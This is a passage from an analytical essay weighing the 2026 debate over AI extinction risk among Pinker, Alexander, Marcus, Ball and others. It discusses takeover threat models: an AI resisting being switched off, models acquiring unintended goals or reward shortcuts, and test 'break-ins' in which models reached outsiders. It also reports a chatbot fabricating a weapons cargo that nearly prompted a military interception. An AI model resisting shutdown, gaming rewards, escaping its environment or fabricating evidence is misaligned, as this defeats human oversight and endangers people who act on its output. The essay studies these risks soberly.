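Pinker's argument about experiments is stronger. A superintelligence testing a drug would still have to wait for the cells to grow. But it would need to know only enough to defeat the people trying to stop it. The useful evidence would be a comparison between AI's progress in mathematics, which depends almost entirely on thinking, and its progress in fields such as medicine. If medicine lagged by many years, people would probably have more warning of a takeover.

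Pinker's second argument is that intelligence is different from wanting power. In his view, humans have both because evolution gave them both, but engineers needn't build both into the same machine. This is close to the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom used to support the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that if intelligence brings no particular goals, it doesn't bring kindness either. Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess robot with no desire for power would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

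Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, misses the same point in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), an attack on speculation about AI. Grba objects that Bostrom gives no reason why software should make domination its ultimate purpose, but in Bostrom's argument domination is only a means to some other goal. According to Robbins, Alexander's own answer to Pinker is that a machine can acquire goals its makers never intended, by generalising wrongly from its training or finding shortcuts to a reward. Researchers have seen both in today's models, though on a far smaller scale than the scenario requires.

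Pinker also thinks the paperclip story is self-refuting, because it requires a machine brilliant enough to take over the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted the world turned into paperclips. This would be a good objection if the machine had to misunderstand its makers, but a system can know exactly what they wanted and give it no weight. Replays of the July 2026 incidents showed such a gap between understanding and conduct in several existing models.

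His remaining argument is that people develop technology step by step, test it before they rely on it, and fix what goes wrong. In the November essay, by Robbins's account, he adds that AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people produce is a form of insurance. Alexander expects people to hand over that control. The break-ins support each man in part. They happened during tests, when an engineer would want failures to happen, but the tests let the models reach outsiders. Researchers could track AI's dependence on people by counting, each year, the power stations and chip factories that could run for a month without human staff.

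Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but he also wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030* (2026) that he has never seen a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile one would kill every human being. He thinks people who predict this know nothing about how wars work. He found Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book weak on this point, although he praised it as a call to take AI risk seriously.

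Killing the last few people in bunkers and submarines would indeed be much harder than killing most people. *AI 2027* gives them half a sentence, in which drones kill them. So Marcus gives a reason to think extinction less likely, but hardly any reason to think people are less likely to lose control of their affairs permanently, which would also be a negative Singularity. Specialists in epidemics and warfare could judge particular scenarios in detail, though they might have to keep some of their conclusions secret.

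### Moods with decimal points

Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Robbins quotes Pinker dismissing such figures as "moods with decimal points". In a statement that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker had already complained that people who fear AI start from a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one dubious assumption after another.

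A scenario becomes less likely with each step it requires, but several different scenarios can lead to the same disaster. If ten scenarios each have a 2% chance of coming true, and no two can happen together, the chance that one of them comes true is 20%, even though a critic could fairly call each one far-fetched. Pinker's complaint is therefore stronger against *AI 2027* as a prediction than against the general worry.

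In his November essay, Pinker also makes fun of the date. He notes that *AI 2027*'s forecasters gave 2027 as their "modal (most likely) year", then only about six weeks away, though he mentions that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the modal year, but there is an 80% chance that the event will happen in another year or not at all. The date also refers to the arrival of extremely capable AI. In the passage Pinker quotes at the start of his essay, the machines don't kill everyone until mid-2030.

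Nobody can score a forecast of extinction afterwards, but people can score forecasts about nearer-term questions. Alexander did better than Pinker on the trophies, and a few dozen such results would be some evidence of whose judgement of AI progress to trust. They would be weaker evidence about extinction, because someone can correctly predict how fast machines will improve and still be wrong about what the machines will do.

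### Giving up

In 2018 Pinker also objected to the warnings themselves. If humanity is finished, he asked, why should anybody give up fossil fuels or press governments about nuclear weapons? He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of the people who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the world's future looked grim, so they had to concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. He thought writers on technological risk rarely considered how a constant "drumbeat of doom" affects people.

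Émile Torres, who had written a book about such risks, objected in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*. In the book, Torres had stressed how much good a long future could hold and endorsed "conditional optimism", the economist Paul Romer's term for hope that depends on people doing the necessary work. The book shows that a writer can describe a grave danger without telling readers to despair, though one example doesn't show that the rest of the literature is hopeful.

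The survey only weakly supports Pinker. Gloomy people may expect the worst and also keep to themselves, without either attitude causing the other. About half of all respondents agreed with the statement about looking after themselves, so a majority among the pessimists is not very surprising. Nearly 80% also agreed that people must transform their way of life to create a better future, so many evidently thought both that the future looked grim and that something should be done about it. The experiments on fear appeals point the same way, since frightening messages on average moved people slightly in the intended direction.

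Those experiments mostly tested single messages, but Pinker worries about the effect of years of them. A fairer test would follow several thousand students for five years and record how much they read about extinction, whether they save money or train for long careers, and whether they vote, donate or write to politicians. People who are merely alarmed might save less and campaign more, while fatalists would do less of both.

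Alexander supports a global pause, but in the autumn he came out against people who advocate mainly or only that AI workers "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). He thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue, and then tell others to stop. He also thinks it obvious that public resignations work.

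Coxon's resignation is his best example. Anthropic lost one researcher, whom it could presumably replace, but the announcement reached an enormous audience. If Coxon had left quietly, hardly anything would have changed. He might have had much of the same effect by saying the same things while staying, though fewer people would have believed him. This leaves Alexander and Mowshowitz with the question of whether the next ten resignations would get anything like the same attention or the public would soon get used to them, and evidence could help to answer it.

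### Which dangers get the attention

Three days after Coxon's announcement, Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, published *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself* (2026). He warned that people who blindly believe advocates of the extinction scenario will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval from AI changing how people work and communicate. The day before, Marcus had written that AI was already doing harm, and that a constant focus on "end-of-the-world fantasies" had made things worse.

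Branko Marcetic argues in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) that people are so fixed on future superintelligence that they forget the risks of flawed systems already in use. He cites CNN's account of an American military analyst who used a chatbot that spring to prepare a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft had already taken off to help intercept the ship when officials looked into the report and called off the operation. Marcetic wants people to stop treating rogue AI agents as the main story, but not to stop investigating them.

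Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, describes the history of the two camps in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). Aaronson had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing until he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. He then found that the two communities despised each other, and compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. Groups that compete for the same money and airtime have a reason to see each other's success as their own loss, whether or not the public's attention is fixed.

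For individual readers, the best reply is the experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, in which headlines about extinction left people just as worried about present harms. Editors and legislators may behave differently. Even so, CNN published its report on the Chinese ship on 18 September, in the middle of the uproar over extinction. We can't tell from one story how many others editors dropped, but it counts against the view that extinction had pushed everything else out of the news.

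Counting news stories and legislative hearings about jobs, biased software and military errors for several months on either side of 8 September could settle part of this dispute. The comparison would have to allow for the election campaign, which took space from all other news. If coverage of these present harms fell while coverage of other business and science held steady, Albergotti would have a strong case. If coverage of present harms rose, the alarm probably brought more attention to AI as a whole.

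The ship incident also makes near and distant dangers harder to separate. If the Americans had boarded the ship and the Chinese had fought back, a chatbot's fabrication might have started a war between two nuclear powers. No superintelligence would have been involved, but many of the precautions against one would still have helped, such as having a person check the evidence before anyone acts on it.

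### Who gains from the warnings

Some critics suspect that AI companies encourage fear of AI for their own benefit. In *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026), the columnist George Pitcher argues that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry warns that it will kill us all, because scare stories bring attention and investment. Alexander lists three versions of the suspicion. Companies might be boasting, since an AI that could kill everyone could surely handle a customer's paperwork. They might want to keep plagiarism and water use out of the newspapers. Or they might hope that governments will trust only a few big companies with such a dangerous product and ban the rest.

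Alexander calls all of these stories clearly false and gives three reasons. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Besides the survey of AI researchers, he cites people who gave something up to leave. Daniel Kokotajlo risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and he thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI will kill everyone. Paul Christiano also left OpenAI and later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

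This is good evidence that the fear doesn't depend on a salary from an AI company. It doesn't quite show that outsiders are "just as" worried, because Alexander has no survey in which both groups answered the same question. People who resign in protest are the most worried of those who worked there, so they don't represent everyone who left. And Hinton, whom Alexander presents as independent, had worked at Google for ten years before he began his warnings. An anonymous survey of researchers with similar experience, half in companies and half in universities, would provide a much better comparison.

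His second reason is that the people now giving the warnings gave them before they had anything to sell, as Dario Amodei did in 2013. Amodei's behaviour at OpenAI would also be odd for someone who had invented the danger as advertising. According to Alexander, he kept insisting that the company's work was too dangerous to release, and led a faction that usually lost to the president, Greg Brockman, and his more commercial allies.

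But a sincere belief can still be convenient. A dentist who believes in regular check-ups also earns money from them, and may recommend them more often when business is slow. Someone could test whether companies use the danger this way by dating their public warnings over ten years and checking whether they cluster before fundraising, before votes on legislation, or after worrying test results. Pitcher's theory predicts warnings when AI is out of the news, but AI was in the news in September 2026, a few weeks after the public learned of the break-in at Hugging Face.

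Alexander's third reason is that such plots would be incredibly stupid. This is fairly convincing about the boast, because a company that says its product may kill its customers invites regulation, lawsuits and resignations. It is less convincing about the plan to shut out rivals, because companies in other industries have often benefited from rules that newcomers struggled to meet.

The details of the rules are better evidence of whether they are meant to shut out rivals than anyone's supposed motives. California's SB 1047 would have burdened the largest companies more than newcomers, and several of the largest opposed it. The proposals of 2026 are harder to judge. A slowdown that applied only to the leading companies would let others catch up, while one that held every company to the same limited rate of improvement would preserve the leaders' advantage. To assess a suspected plot, it would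 therefore help to know which companies a limit would apply to and who asked for that wording.

### A story that its tellers believe

In his Prospect essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball makes a version of the charge that doesn't assume a conspiracy. He argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate for years, drawing on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people can't understand. He thinks the companies have been so successful that they now seem to believe the myth themselves. He was dismayed that journalists asked so little about where Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's claims came from. The interviewer on the BBC's *Newsnight* could only reply "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton said that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable".

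Alexander's evidence of sincerity doesn't answer this, because Ball accepts that the speakers may be sincere. But in 1965 I. J. Good wrote about machines that people might fail to control, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge wrote about extinction, before there were companies like OpenAI to impose anything. Ball himself mentions the earlier warnings of Bostrom and Stephen Hawking. So the industry didn't invent the story, but it may well have decided who gets to tell it on television. Counting the guests on news programmes that September by current and former employer would show whether Ball is right about that.

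Grba makes a similar complaint about universities and research institutes. He argues that existential risk became an academic field with money from the technology industry, and that institutes close to the companies help them spread speculation. These ties are a reason to check the field's work carefully. Tobacco companies paid for research that misled people about smoking, but scientists exposed it by examining the research and not just by tracing its funding. Bostrom's arguments should be judged by the same standards whether or not an industrialist's grant funded them.

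Marcus judges the warnings by their results. He believes people at OpenAI and Anthropic really are afraid, and he defended Coxon against false stories about his career. But he thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors put in billions more each time somebody says AI will kill everyone. By his estimate, people who believe this have raised perhaps a billion dollars for their own work, yet none of it has produced a demonstrated solution to the core problem.

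The founding of DeepMind and OpenAI gives Marcus some support. His claim about investors is harder to accept without figures, since new warnings and new models usually appear in the same months, and investors may be paying for the models. A useful test would compare investment in the weeks after warnings that came without a product, such as Coxon's, with investment in the weeks after product launches that came without a warning. Marcus could be right about all of this even if the danger were worse than Coxon thinks, in which case the companies' growing wealth would matter more.

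### Being believed

People who dismiss the danger also have financial backing. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), Tyler Johnston used AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets by dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some tweets called effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much AI safety work, a "doomer cult". Others tied AI safety to the "woke left" or attacked METR, the testing organisation that Amodei had named in his essay. Each line of attack spiked right after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-supported political groups.

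Johnston concludes that the accusation of a paid campaign fits the accusers as well as it fits their targets. His method can't show how much of the backlash was paid for, because he searched for accounts that were already pushing these arguments. Some frequent posters had no known links to the industry, and a few were on the left and thought the fears were industry hype. But his findings make it harder to say that "the industry" wants people to be afraid, because different parts of it want different things. A reader who distrusts every message backed by corporate money would have to distrust both sides.

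He thinks the campaign is working in many ways. The White House repeated a Pentagon account's slogan, "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Donald Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. If safety researchers have lost the trust of people in power, that is a serious setback. But it isn't clear that the warnings caused it, since companies that oppose regulation would have attacked its supporters however politely they spoke. Johnston also cites polling by Blue Rose Research that found AI had gained more importance to the public in a week than in the past year. People can pay more attention to a subject and trust its experts less, so this doesn't settle the matter either.

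To measure credibility, pollsters would have to ask about it directly. They could show one random group a researcher who predicts extinction and recommends a safety test, and show another group the same researcher recommending the test for a milder reason. If fewer people in the first group accepted the recommendation, the prediction would have hurt the researcher's credibility. The pollsters should run the experiment separately with congressional staff, engineers and the general public, because the same warning could impress voters and embarrass engineers.

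A long run of years without catastrophe can discredit an accurate estimate of the risk, and may do so more effectively than opponents can. If AI has caused no catastrophe by 2036, many people will say that Hubinger was wrong to put the risk of extinction within ten years above 10%, even though he thought this outcome was the most likely. A reader who began by giving equal odds to a 10% risk and to no risk should still give the 10% estimate a probability of about 47% after ten safe years, because survival was 90% likely on the first view and certain on the second. Few people will do this calculation.

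Researchers can protect themselves to some extent by making smaller predictions that people can check sooner. One example is Amodei's warning that a group of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027, because testers can use a closed network to measure much of what such a group can do. Amodei will have to explain his warning if the agents turn out to be nowhere near this capable, and people who thought it was a sales pitch will have to explain their view if the agents come close.
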